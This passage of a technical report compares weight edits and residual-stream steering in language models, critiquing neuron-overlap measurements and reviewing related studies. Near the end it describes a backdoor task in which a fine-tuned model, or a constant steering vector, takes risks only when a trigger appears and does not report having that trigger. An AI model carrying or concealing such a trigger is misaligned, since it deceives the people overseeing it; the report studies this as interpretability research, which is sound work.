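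ROME's edit, by contrast, depends on the input as much as possible, something like a steering vector that switches on for a single subject. Ma and colleagues describe its rank-one update as injecting a steering vector. The vector's direction is the difference between the new value and the layer's old output for the fact's subject. Its strength is 1 when the activations match the key for that subject, and the update is designed to keep it small for other activations.

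### Small changes to a gated feed-forward layer

The matches so far hold for changes of any size. Fine-tuning that also changes the matrices before W_down is harder to match, because its effect passes through a nonlinear function. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* analyses this case to first order, keeping effects proportional to the weight change and dropping those that grow with its square.

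Llama, Gemma and Qwen models all use gated feed-forward networks. Let h be the vector that enters the network. The network calculates

p = W_gate h, q = W_up h, n = φ(p) ⊙ q,

and writes W_down n to the stream. Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The analysis compares two small changes.

If one steers before the network by replacing h with h + Δh, the output changes by approximately

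W_down [φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (W_gate Δh) + φ(p) ⊙ (W_up Δh)].

If one fine-tunes all three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

W_down [φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (ΔW_gate h) + φ(p) ⊙ (ΔW_up h)] + ΔW_down n.

The terms in brackets have the same form in both cases because each describes how the neuron activations respond to a change in p and q. The final term, ΔW_down n, appears only under fine-tuning. It is the change in what the neurons write when their activations stay the same. Steering before the network has no such term because it changes the activations but not the columns of W_down. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned only W_down, this term was the whole edit.

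Steering before the network with a fixed vector, the usual method, can't account for this part of fine-tuning. The researchers conclude the same about all steering before the network, which is a little too strong. To first order, steering multiplies Δh by a square matrix. If that matrix is invertible, there is a Δh that produces any given small change in the output, including ΔW_down n. But this Δh would differ from token to token, which a fixed vector can't do, and it might have to be so large that the approximation fails.

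The matching terms can also differ in value, because fine-tuning can change W_gate and W_up independently, whereas a single Δh has to produce the change in both p and q.

### Steering after the whole layer

Adding a vector after the feed-forward network avoids the problem because the vector doesn't pass through any neurons. Setting Δh = ΔW_down n gives exactly the missing term.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* recommends steering one step later, after the layer has added the network's output back to the stream. The paper calls this position post-block, a block being one attention module plus one feed-forward network. Fine-tuning usually changes attention too, and some of that change reaches the stream without going through the feed-forward network. At the post-block position, one can define

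Δh = h_fine-tuned − h_base

and capture the effect of every changed matrix up to that point. The paper calls this vector the oracle, since one would need the fine-tuned model to calculate it.

Steering just before the addition is equivalent to steering just after it if Δh is a constant, as with a plain steering vector, or if it can be chosen freely at each token. The position matters for an adapter, which is a small trained function that calculates Δh from the vector it receives. An adapter placed directly after the feed-forward network receives only that network's output, while a post-block adapter receives the whole stream. In the paper's extreme example, W_down is zero, so the network's output is always zero and an adapter that reads it can only add a constant.

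To estimate how much an adapter after the feed-forward network would miss, the researchers measured the length of the network's output in a Llama-3.2 model on Winogrande, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The output was 40 to 70% as long as the full post-block vector, depending on the layer. This doesn't establish their conclusion that steering at that point covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning, because the length of an output doesn't determine the length of a change to it. Lengths also don't add up like shares of a total. For example, two perpendicular vectors of equal length are each 71% as long as their sum. The measurement does show that such an adapter works from only part of the stream.

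A post-block adapter is also limited, because it receives only the sum of the feed-forward network's output and the rest of the residual stream. If those two parts occupy separate directions, a linear post-block adapter can exactly copy an adapter placed after the feed-forward network. If they overlap, the copy is usually only approximate.

### What each kind of edit cannot do alone

The same overlap limits what steering can do in place of fine-tuning. Let x be the stream that enters a feed-forward network, and let F(x) be the list of neuron activations. After the network has run, the stream is

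x + W F(x), where W is W_down.

The first term travels along the skip connection, the route by which the stream passes a layer unchanged. Proposition 4.1 of the paper holds F fixed and compares two edits:

- Fine-tuning W gives x + (W + ΔW)F(x). The term x is the same as before.
- Linear steering after the block multiplies the total by I + D, where I is the identity matrix and D is trained. The result is (I + D)x + (I + D)W F(x). Both terms change, but the same matrix multiplies them.

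In the paper's example, x is a single number, F(x) is ReLU(x), and the unedited layer gives x + ReLU(x). This is 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Suppose we want the layer to give 2x, so that the outputs become 2 and −2. Fine-tuning can produce x + α ReLU(x) for any α, but at x = −1 the ReLU is zero and the output remains −1. Steering can produce β(x + ReLU(x)), but getting 2 at x = 1 requires β = 1, while getting −2 at x = −1 requires β = 2. Using both edits with β = 2 and α = 0 gives 2x for every x. A constant steering vector would not help, since it would move both outputs by the same amount.

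In general, using both edits can multiply x by any invertible matrix A and F(x) by any matrix B, with D = A − I and ΔW = A⁻¹B − W. (The paper's proof has (A − I)⁻¹B in place of A⁻¹B, apparently by mistake.) The researchers also trained both kinds of update together, which helped on some tasks but not on others.

It is unclear how much this limit matters in a real model. In the example, a second neuron that calculates ReLU(−x) would remove the limit, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and fine-tuning could add another x to the output. The paper acknowledges that the argument depends on F being unable to represent its own input. Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of their activations may recover much of x. Full fine-tuning can also change F and the way later layers read the stream.

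### How close trained steering came to fine-tuning

The researchers tested post-block steering by training adapters of the form

h ← h + W_2 W_1 h,

where W_1 reduces the stream to eight numbers and W_2 expands them again. They put one in every layer of four models with between one and eight billion parameters, and trained each model separately on six tasks, which covered reading comprehension, common sense, science questions, mathematics and nested list operations. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the adapters had at most about 0.04% as many trainable parameters.

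Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. In Qwen3-4B, the adapters were 3.1 points behind on the list operations and 2.4 behind on Winogrande. LoRA, with roughly ten times as many trainable parameters, did worse than the adapters in the two smallest models and better in Qwen3-4B. The fine-tuning scores come from single runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one method is better.

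Where the new adapters intervene can't fully explain their good results. LoReFT also edits the residual stream, yet it finished 2.8 to 10.9 points behind fine-tuning even when the researchers gave it the same number of trainable parameters and applied it at every layer. It differs from the new adapters in the constraints on its matrices and in acting only on prompt tokens. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effects of where to intervene from those of how to intervene.

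The adapters differ a lot from the steering vectors used for concepts. They compute a new Δh at every token and were trained on thousands of task examples. A version closer to concept steering, which trained one constant vector per layer, scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average. Even this version had a trained vector in every layer, whereas a typical anger vector is an average difference in activations, added at one layer. Results on reasoning tasks may also be a poor guide to emotional tone.

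Equal accuracy wouldn't establish that the two methods changed the residual stream in the same way, and the comparison with full fine-tuning covered scores, not internal states. The researchers find some support for the first-order analysis in a test where nonlinear adapters did about as well as linear ones in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. This suggests that a linear function of the stream is enough for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the changes were small. The approximation can fail badly when changes are large. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is −1, the neuron is inactive, and the first-order formula predicts that it will stay inactive whatever is added to its input. But adding 2 raises its activation to 1. Editing a concept strongly enough to be obvious in the text may well require changes large enough to activate neurons in this way.

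### What the two families classify

Researchers might classify an edit as weight-based or residual-stream by where they store the change, when the model applies it, or whether it depends on the input. The table lists edits that code can make while the model runs, along with the stored weights that would have exactly the same effect in a model like Llama-3.

| Edit while the model runs | Same edit in stored weights | Does Δh depend on the input? |
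|---|---|---|
| Add kv to the stream at every token | Add kv to the bias of W_down | No |
| Add a constant c to neuron j | Add c·w_j to the bias | No |
| Multiply neuron j by β | Multiply column w_j by β | Yes |
| Hold neuron j at C | Set w_j to zero and add C·w_j to the bias | Yes |
| Remove u after every module | Use W − uuᵀW in every matrix that writes to the stream, and remove u from h_0 | Yes |
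| Run a LoRA's thin matrices beside W | Add αBA to W | Yes |
| Hold an SAE feature at C | None without an extra neuron that reads the stream at that point | Yes |

The usual labels, "weight-based" and "residual-stream", don't depend on whether a method's change to the activations varies with the input. Sorting methods that way would group an SAE edit with fine-tuning a weight matrix, because both changes vary with the input, and a steering vector with a fine-tuned bias, because both add a constant vector. The labels don't depend on whether the edit happens before or during inference either, since a LoRA counts as weight-based whether one merges it into W or runs it separately.

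Where the change is stored comes closest to separating weight-based from residual-stream methods. Fine-tuning and LoRA store it in trained matrices, while steering vectors and SAE edits usually keep it in separate code. Neuron editing is the exception, since it counts as weight-based only because an equivalent weight edit exists. If that were enough, constant steering vectors and the removal of a direction would also count as weight-based, and the SAE edit would be the only one in the table left in the residual-stream family. Even the SAE edit can be written into the weights by adding one neuron and a bias, and a trained post-block adapter is already a small network with its own weights.

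The labels "weight-based" and "residual-stream" therefore mainly indicate where a researcher stored the change, and that location doesn't determine Δh. Δh depends on what the edit reads, such as the neuron activations, the whole stream or nothing, and on which directions it can write.

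## Do the two families pick out the same neurons?

A method's label is a poor guide to its Δh, so researchers have to measure what two edits have in common. Han and colleagues listed the neurons that matter most to each method and counted how many each pair of lists shared. This is the second of the five meanings of "the same components", the same neurons inferred.

They did this for six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In each model they chose a shallow, a middle and a deep layer (5, 20 and 30 of Llama's 32 layers, and 5, 15 and 24 of Gemma's 26, counting from 0). Longer lists share more neurons by chance, so they gave every list the same length, J, set by the 400 to 500 neurons that neuron editing selects.

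### How the researchers chose the neurons

For neuron editing, the list consists of the neurons that the method rescales, which are those with high attribution scores.

For fine-tuning, the researchers compared each column of W_down before and after training:

change(j) = ‖w_j after − w_j before‖ / ‖w_j before‖.

One weight-based method selects the J columns with the largest relative change. In the toy model, training changed column 3 from (1, 1) to (1, 1.5). The change has length 0.5 and the original column has length 1.41, so the relative change is 35%. The other columns stayed the same, so neuron 3 ranks first.

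Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders don't change any neuron in the edited layer, so the researchers calculated which change in the activations, Δn, would have had the same effect:

W_down Δn = Δh.

In Llama-3-8B this is a set of 4,096 equations with 14,336 unknowns, so it has many solutions. To choose one, the researchers used the pseudo-inverse of W_down, written W⁺. This matrix turns Δh into the solution with the smallest sum of squares. They then divided by the neuron's current activation,

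ratio(j) = (W⁺Δh)_j / n_j,

and took the J neurons with the highest ratios. A ratio of 2 means that one would have to triple the neuron's activation.

### What they found

The table gives the percentage of neurons that each pair of lists shared, averaged over the six emotions. A dash marks layers where the researchers had not found SAE features for all six.

| Model and layer | SAE and steering | Neuron editing and fine-tuning | Neuron editing and SAE | Neuron editing and steering | Fine-tuning and SAE | Fine-tuning and steering |
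|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 66.39 | 6.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 65.27 | 9.26 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | – | 4.93 | – | 0.08 | – | 1.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 67.76 | 6.22 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 4.57 | 4.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | – | 5.01 | – | 0.60 | – | 4.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | – | 7.73 | – | 0.08 | – | 3.33 |

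In the abstract, Han and colleagues report high neuron overlap within both families. The table supports this only for the residual-stream family, where the lists share about two thirds of their neurons. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously describe the overlap between neuron editing and fine-tuning as low but "significantly higher" than the overlap across families, which they report as zero. They conclude that the results support dividing the methods into two families that operate differently.

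The word "significantly" doesn't refer to a statistical test, and the gap is sometimes small. In layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning shared 5.01% of its neurons with neuron editing and 4.35% with steering, so the two families are barely distinct there.

Han and colleagues also suggest that a developer could use the lists to track a concept's neurons while a model is trained further, and repeat the edit when those neurons shift. This would work only if the lists depend mainly on the concept, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

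### Many changes in activation have the same effect

The criticism from here until the discussion of other studies is this report's own analysis. It uses toy numbers and simplified assumptions, and includes no new measurements of the two models.

Suppose a steering vector adds Δh = (0, 2) in the toy model, whose columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The pseudo-inverse gives Δn = (−0.67, 1.33, 0.67), so all three neurons appear to take part. But (0, 2, 0), which uses only neuron 2, and (−2, 0, 2), which doesn't use neuron 2, both produce the same Δh.

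These solutions differ by multiples of (1, 1, −1), which W_down maps to zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such directions causally disconnected. Llama-3-8B has at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 independent directions of this kind in each layer. Movement along them doesn't change the residual stream, so we couldn't tell which neurons produced Δh even if we knew it exactly. The pseudo-inverse picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is a sensible convention but may not match the neuron changes that produced Δh.

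We can test the procedure on an edit whose correct answer we know. Tripling neuron 3 in the toy model gives Δh = (2, 2). Applying the pseudo-inverse to this Δh gives estimated activation changes of (0.67, 0.67, 1.33). Dividing these by the activations 2, 0.1 and 1 gives ratios of 0.33, 6.7 and 1.33. The procedure therefore ranks neuron 2 first, even though the edit changed only neuron 3.

The order of the calculation also matters. Han and colleagues define the ratio as the new activation minus the old one, divided by the old one, and then give the formula with W⁺Δh. The two agree only if one solves for the change in the activations. Applying W⁺ to the network's whole output would make the activations appear to change even without an edit. The unedited toy output (3, 1.1) would give (1.63, −0.27, 1.37) instead of the true (2, 0.1, 1). This error would be the same for every edit on a given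 token, so it would make the SAE and steering lists more alike. The published formula avoids the problem if the code followed it.

In Gemma-2-2B the equation itself is only approximate, because the model rescales each feed-forward output.

### Dividing by a small activation

In the toy example, the steering vector (0, 2) gives ratios of −0.33, 13.3 and 0.67. Neuron 2 has by far the largest ratio, mainly because its activation is only 0.1.

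The vector (2, 0) has nothing to do with anger. It gives inferred changes of (1.33, −0.67, 0.67) and ratios of 0.67, −6.7 and 0.67. Neuron 2 again has the ratio with the largest magnitude. The ratio is negative, so neuron 2 ranks last this time, but it would rank first for the vector (−2, 0). A nearly silent neuron therefore tends to rank at the top or bottom, whatever the vector represents.

Many neurons in Llama-3-8B have activations close to zero. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, plotted activations from three of its layers on ordinary web text. Inside the feed-forward network, the values resembled a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero. Older models with ReLU networks have many activations of exactly zero, for which the ratio would be undefined because it divides by the activation. According to *Universal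 Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), the gated networks in current models typically have no exact zeros but are still effectively sparse. The ratio is therefore usually defined in these models, but it is often very large.

Neuron editing favours neurons with high activations because its score multiplies the gradient by the activation, whereas the rule for steering favours neurons with low activations. In neuron editing, a neuron with 5% of the average activation would need a gradient 20 times as large to get the same score as an average neuron. These opposite biases would make the two lists differ even if the edits had the same effect.

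In the toy model, if each list holds one neuron, neuron editing and fine-tuning both select neuron 3, while steering and the SAE both select neuron 2. Overlap is 100% within each family and zero across them, an extreme case of the pattern that Han and colleagues report. Yet on this token fine-tuning adds (0, 0.5) to the stream, which is the steering vector (0, 2) at a quarter of its strength.

Another published rule removes the disagreement in this example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied the same six emotions, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They calculated a direction v for each emotion and ranked neurons by how much each one contributes to it:

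contribution(j) = n_j (w_j · v).

Here each neuron's contribution is multiplied by its activation. An attribution score has nearly the same form, because changing n_j moves the stream along w_j. If g is the gradient of the word's probability with respect to the stream, the score is approximately n_j (w_j · g). The two rankings match when v and g point in the same direction. In the toy example, v = (0, 1) gives contributions of 0, 0.1 and 1, the same as the attribution scores, so neuron editing and steering would share their top neuron under this rule.

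### How much overlap the rule creates by itself

Two random lists of 450 neurons from Llama's 14,336 would share about 3% of their members on average (450/14,336). For Gemma-2-2B, the figure is about 5%, since its layers have 9,216 neurons according to *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). These percentages assume that all the selected neurons are in the edited layer, which the paper does not confirm. If neuron editing selected neurons from several layers, J and the chance overlap would both be smaller in each layer.

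However, random lists are the wrong baseline for comparing the SAE with steering, because both ratios have the same denominator. A neuron that is nearly silent on a given token has a small denominator in both ratios. We can calculate how much overlap this creates.

Let X and Y be the changes that the pseudo-inverse assigns to one neuron for two different edits, scaled to have the same typical size. Let n be the neuron's current activation. The neuron enters the list for the first edit if X/n exceeds some high threshold T. Whether X is positive or negative, this means n must lie between 0 and X/T, an interval of width |X|/T next to zero.

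Suppose the density of n is continuous and positive at zero, with value f(0), and n is independent of X and Y. For a short list T is large, the interval is narrow, and the probability of selection is approximately

f(0) |X| / T.

To enter both lists, the neuron needs an X and a Y of the same sign, and n must fall in the narrower of the two intervals. The expected overlap is therefore the average of min(|X|, |Y|), counted as zero when the signs differ, divided by the average of |X|. For any pair of numbers, that minimum equals

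(|X| + |Y| − |X − Y|) / 2.

If X and Y are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, the average of |X − Y| is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the average of |X|. Substituting this gives

overlap = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two unrelated edits have ρ = 0 and an expected overlap of 29%. In lists of 450 neurons, that is about 132 shared neurons, compared with 14 for random lists. At ρ = 0.5 the overlap is 50%, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 78%. Two opposite edits have ρ = −1 and their lists share no neurons, so the ranking does not show when two edits use the same neurons in opposite directions.

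The observed 66% requires ρ to be about 0.77. If W_down scaled every direction in the stream equally, ρ would equal the cosine similarity between the two injected changes. The SAE and the steering vector therefore seem to agree well beyond the baseline. But both calculations use the same W⁺ and activations, so this agreement comes from the injected changes. One could measure it by comparing the two Δh directly, without assigning any neurons.

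A correlation of 0.77 is also rather high, given that the SAE's Δh includes its reconstruction error here. Even if the anger feature pointed exactly along the steering vector, an unrelated error 0.83 times as long as the intended change would lower the correlation to 0.77.

### How far to trust the 29%

The measured activations fit the assumption about n fairly well. Liu and colleagues found a high density around zero, and Yang and colleagues found that half of the activations were negative in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. If activations followed a Laplace distribution and the list contained 3% of the layer's neurons, the average selected neuron would have an activation only about 5% as large as the layer's average. The density is almost flat over such a small range, so lists of this length should be short enough for the approximation to hold.

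Neurons may also differ in their typical activation, or in how large a change the pseudo-inverse tends to assign them. If these differences are unrelated to how well the two edits agree, they affect both lists equally and cancel out of the formula.

Other simplifications could change the result:

- The distribution of X and Y may have heavier tails than a Gaussian.
- An SAE edit depends on the stream, which includes the output of the neurons being ranked, so X may not be independent of n.
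- The formula assumes that both lists use the same tokens. With different texts, the two denominators would differ and the baseline would fall towards that of random lists.
- The published formula ranks ratios by their signed value. If the code ranked them by size instead, unrelated edits would share 59% of their neurons, and the observed 66% would be only slightly above the baseline.

The paper doesn't explain how it combined results from different tokens, but the researchers probably made new lists for different inputs and averaged the overlaps. In a list of 400 to 500 neurons, one shared neuron amounts to 0.2 to 0.25% and two amount to 0.4 to 0.5%. A single pair of such lists therefore can't produce the 0.29% overlap between neuron editing and the SAE for happiness and sadness in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. If the researchers used the same inputs for the SAE and steering, as seems likely,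 the shared denominator would have its full effect. Averaging the ratios before ranking wouldn't necessarily reduce that effect, because one activation close to zero can dominate an average.

### What the baselines imply for each pair

| Pair | Llama-3-8B (random lists: 3%) | Gemma-2-2B (random lists: 5%) | Likely effect of the selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and steering | 65–66% | 68% | Raise overlap to about 29% for unrelated edits |
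| Neuron editing and fine-tuning | 5–9% | 5–8% | Raise it, since both favour active neurons |
| Neuron editing and SAE | 0.4–1% | 0.8% | Push it towards zero |
| Neuron editing and steering | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.8% | Push it towards zero |
| Fine-tuning and SAE | 1–3% | 5% | Probably lower it somewhat |
| Fine-tuning and steering | 1–3% | 3–4% | Probably lower it somewhat |

The neuron lists from neuron editing and the residual-stream methods overlap much less than random lists would. In layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, they share about two neurons, whereas random lists would share 14. If the methods simply used unrelated neurons, we would expect them to share about 14 too. Something must be reducing the overlap, and an obvious candidate is that the two families treat the activation in opposite ways. These figures therefore can't show that the two families work through different neurons.

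The neurons picked out by fine-tuning and by the residual-stream methods overlap at or somewhat below the level expected by chance. Because gradient steps scale with activation, the columns that change most tend to belong to active neurons. This bias toward active neurons should be weaker than for neuron editing, because the changes accumulate over many texts and a neuron that was active during training can have low activation on the token where the ratio is calculated. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step would weaken the bias further.

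In Llama-3-8B, neuron editing and fine-tuning share more neurons than two random lists would, from 1.6 times as many in layer 5 to three times as many in layer 20. In layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap is exactly what chance would give. The overlap also varies by emotion. In layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, it is 8.95% for disgust but only 3.69% for fear, which is within the normal variation of random lists. Both rules favour active neurons, so even the overlap above chance may have nothing to do with emotion.

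### Controls that are missing

The overlap between the SAE and steering hardly varies. It lies between 65% and 68% for every emotion in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, and the averages for layer 20 and for Gemma-2-2B fall in the same range. Yet the success rate of steering in layer 30 ranged from 47% for anger to 84% for happiness. If the overlap measured how closely the two methods match on a concept, we might expect it to vary more across emotions, depths and models. Its stability suggests, but doesn't prove, that the overlap is partly a result of how it is measured.

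A few inexpensive tests would help to settle the matter:

- Compare the SAE list for anger with the steering list for happiness. If the overlap is still about 66%, it doesn't reflect anger.
- Replace the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. The calculation above predicts about 29%.
- Rank the neurons by W⁺Δh without dividing by the activation, or by their contribution to the direction, as Wang and colleagues do.
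- Calculate Δh for neuron editing and fine-tuning as well, and apply one rule to all four methods. This would also reveal whether the rule can recover the neurons that neuron editing really changed.

No published replication seems to include these tests, but other studies have compared lists of neurons in related ways, and some supply part of what is missing.

### Other comparisons of neurons

Comparing weights and comparing activations can select mostly different parts of a model for the same edit. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the channels of the mathematical and general versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A channel is a single output of any module, so the term covers more than neurons. They selected the 1% of channels whose weights differed most between the versions, and the 1% whose activations differed most on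 a given kind of question. The two selections shared between 3.8% and 5.6% of their channels, while two random selections of the same size would be expected to share 1%.

The low overlap shows that large changes in weights and large changes in activations often occur in different places. It can't show that two editing methods work differently, because both selections described the difference between the same two models. An overlap of 6% between neuron editing and fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that those methods differ.

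The same study shows that one selection rule can give similar lists for different abilities. When Jin and colleagues selected channels by activation difference alone, the lists for mathematics and science shared 68% of their channels in English and 81% in Arabic. Across the two languages, the overlap was 21 to 31%. They interpret this lower overlap as a sign that abilities occupy separate channels, although it is still more than 20 times what chance would produce. The 68% and 81% figures are a reason for caution about the 66% overlap for the SAE and steering, since lists for different subjects can overlap that much.

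*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compares repeated runs of the same method. The researchers used different random seeds to train five models with supervised fine-tuning and five with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The "safety neurons" identified in different runs overlapped by more than 95%. Han and colleagues report no such figure for their lists, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between neuron editing and fine-tuning would also appear between two runs of fine-tuning.

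The two methods also differ in timing, since neuron editing selects neurons in the original model, while the fine-tuning list depends on the changes made by training. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) argues that the mechanisms behind a task can change drastically during fine-tuning, so neurons located beforehand give a biased picture of the ones that matter afterwards. If so, some disagreement between the lists is to be expected even with perfect measures.

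Looking only at W_down may add to the problem in ordinary fine-tuning. *Weight Patching* (2026) located neurons using different parts of the gated feed-forward network, averaging over six instruction-following tasks. Using only W_gate or W_up, the matrices that form the activations, recovered much of the full ranking, but using only W_down worked markedly less well. Han and colleagues trained only W_down, so their list covers all the weights that changed. The same rule would miss more in a model whose other matrices had also changed.

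Weight changes and attribution can agree when the task concerns one neuron. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained LoRAs on an introspection task tied to a chosen neuron. The changes to W_up and W_down stood out at that neuron, but the changes to W_gate did not. Attribution, measured as activation times gradient, was also highest there in two examples. An emotion has no designated neuron, so this result does not show that the two measures would agree for emotions.

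A deeper problem is that short lists may leave out most of an edit's effect. A few neurons were enough for one purpose, though, when Wang and colleagues prompted the model to express an emotion and then silenced the neurons that contributed most to the emotion's direction. Silencing two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced how strongly the internal state pointed along that direction, and silencing up to 128 had little further effect. This measure isn't the same as how emotional the text is.

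Yang and colleagues obtained a very different result for toxicity. They trained four models with DPO to produce less toxic text. Separately, they trained a probe and used its weights as a direction for toxicity. Subtracting this direction from the final layer also made the text less toxic, so it works as a steering vector. They then took the 256 neurons in the whole model whose columns of W_down aligned best with the direction, and set their activations in the original model to their average values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, 17% in Mistral-7B and 24% in GPT-2 Medium.

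DPO instead made small changes to the activations of neurons throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons wrote less toxicity after DPO, and the rest wrote more. The size of a neuron's shift had almost no correlation with how well its column aligned with the toxicity direction.

When the researchers copied over the post-DPO activations of all the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO, the text became less toxic than after DPO itself in two models and nearly as non-toxic in the other two. This is partly because the selection keeps the helpful shifts and discards the harmful ones. In a more informative test, which didn't use the DPO model's activations, they rescaled 55% of the neurons by only 1%, up or down according to each neuron's alignment with the toxicity direction and the sign of its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as after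 DPO, although the edited model was somewhat worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

DPO differs from the fine-tuning that Han and colleagues used. Its penalty for moving far from the original model may itself spread the change thinly, and a direction from the final layer may not suit neurons in earlier layers. Still, if an edit to an emotion is spread this widely, a list of 450 neurons covers only a small part of it. Two methods could then have nearly the same effect through thousands of neurons and share hardly any of their top 450.

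## Do fine-tuning and steering push the residual stream in the same direction?

Two edits can push the residual stream in the same direction even if they change few of the same neurons, because different changes in neuron activations can produce the same Δh. Later layers receive only the stream, so comparing Δh tells us more about whether two edits do the same thing than comparing the neurons they change.

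### How to compare directions

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, so the toy steering vector (0, 2) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the fine-tuning shift (0, 0.5). The steering vector's cosine similarity with (2, 2), the result of tripling neuron 3, is 0.71.

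The cosine with an unrelated edit is a better baseline than the cosine between random directions, because any two rounds of training may shift the residual stream in partly similar ways, whatever the texts were about. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. Against that baseline, a cosine of 0.1 would look like strong evidence of agreement even if it came only from this shared shift.

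A trained matrix can write many directions, so one cosine doesn't describe it. Its singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i r_iᵀ.

Here u_i is a direction that the update writes, r_i is the pattern of inputs that triggers it, and σ_i is its strength. To compare two updates, one can take the k strongest directions from each, u_1 to u_k and u′_1 to u′_k, and average the squared dot products:

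overlap = (1/k) Σ (u_i · u′_j)², summed over all pairs.

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace, and about k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional residual stream. Even with an overlap of 1, the two updates can add different vectors at a given token, because different inputs may trigger the directions in each update.

### A LoRA that writes along one line

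Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what LoRAs add to Gemma 3 12B. Out-of-context reasoning means that a fine-tuned model uses what it learned from its training examples to answer a different kind of question. They used four tasks from earlier work:

- **Risky or safe behaviour:** the model learns to pick the risky option (or the safe one) in many scenarios without being told which is which. The test is whether it describes itself as risk-seeking.
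- **Risk backdoor:** the model learns to take risks only when a trigger is present, and the test is whether it reports having a trigger.
- **Locations:** the model learns distances and directions between other cities and "City 12345", and the test is whether it can name the city.
- **Functions:** the model learns the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, and the test is whether it can describe the function.

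The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on W_down in a single layer, then recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 update can write in 64 independent directions, but the cosines between pairs of these vectors were almost always close to 1 in absolute value. This held for every task except the backdoor, for which they didn't report these cosines.

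The cosines are absolute values, so a pair that pushes the stream in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, still scores 1. The result therefore shows that the LoRA writes along one line, but not that it adds the same amount on every token, or even with the same sign. Wang and colleagues tested whether a constant addition would suffice by turning each LoRA into a fixed vector, either the average direction or the first principal component. On the functions task, these vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and generalised less well. So the LoRA's variation between tokens seems to have been useful, even though it stayed close to one line.

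The researchers also measured the 40 vectors before Gemma's rescaling step, so the changes that reach the stream may line up slightly less well.

### Why training might settle on one direction

The way gradient descent changes W_down may be part of the explanation. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on training token s, and n_s the activations there. One step changes W_down by −η Σ g_s n_sᵀ, so on any token t the updated layer adds

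Δh_t = −η Σ (n_s · n_t) g_s, summed over the training tokens.

A constant vector trained at the same point would take the step −η Σ g_s. This step and the change from fine-tuning on token t point in the same direction if the activations on t have about the same dot product with the activations on every training token.

In the toy model, fine-tuning and steering push the residual stream in nearly the same direction. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 on both tokens, so the dot products of the tokens' activations are similar. They are 5.01 for the first token with itself, 4.54 between the two tokens, and 4.41 for the second token with itself. Suppose training pushes the output towards (0.2, 1) on the first token and (−0.2, 1) on the second. The constant steering vector then moves along (0, 2). The weight update adds η times (0.09, 9.55) on the first token and η times (0.03, 8.95) on the second,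 both within one degree of (0, 2).

This covers only one step of plain gradient descent. One would have to measure whether activations in a real model have so much in common, especially on a training example and an account of Trafalgar.

### Training the vector directly

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, which matched or outperformed the LoRAs on the three tasks without a backdoor. The code added the vector only to the last token before the answer in the risky behaviour task, and only to the codename in the locations and functions tasks. The code therefore partly determined where the vector acted, whereas a LoRA has to determine this from the activations.

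The most surprising result came from the backdoor task, where a constant vector at the last token made the model take risks only when the trigger was present, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task. This worked because later attention layers could still respond to the trigger. But neither the vector nor the LoRA made the model report its backdoor, and both scored below the original model on that test. The task therefore can't show whether a LoRA can learn some kinds of out-of-context reasoning that a vector can't.

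The trained vectors imitated fine-tuning well, but they differed from the vectors an ordinary steering recipe gives. For functions and locations, the obvious recipe is to subtract the activation on the codename from the activation on the real name. That vector also worked in early layers. On the functions task, however, its cosine similarity with the trained vector was very low, no higher than with the trained vectors for other functions. Five vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds also had low cosine similarities with each other.

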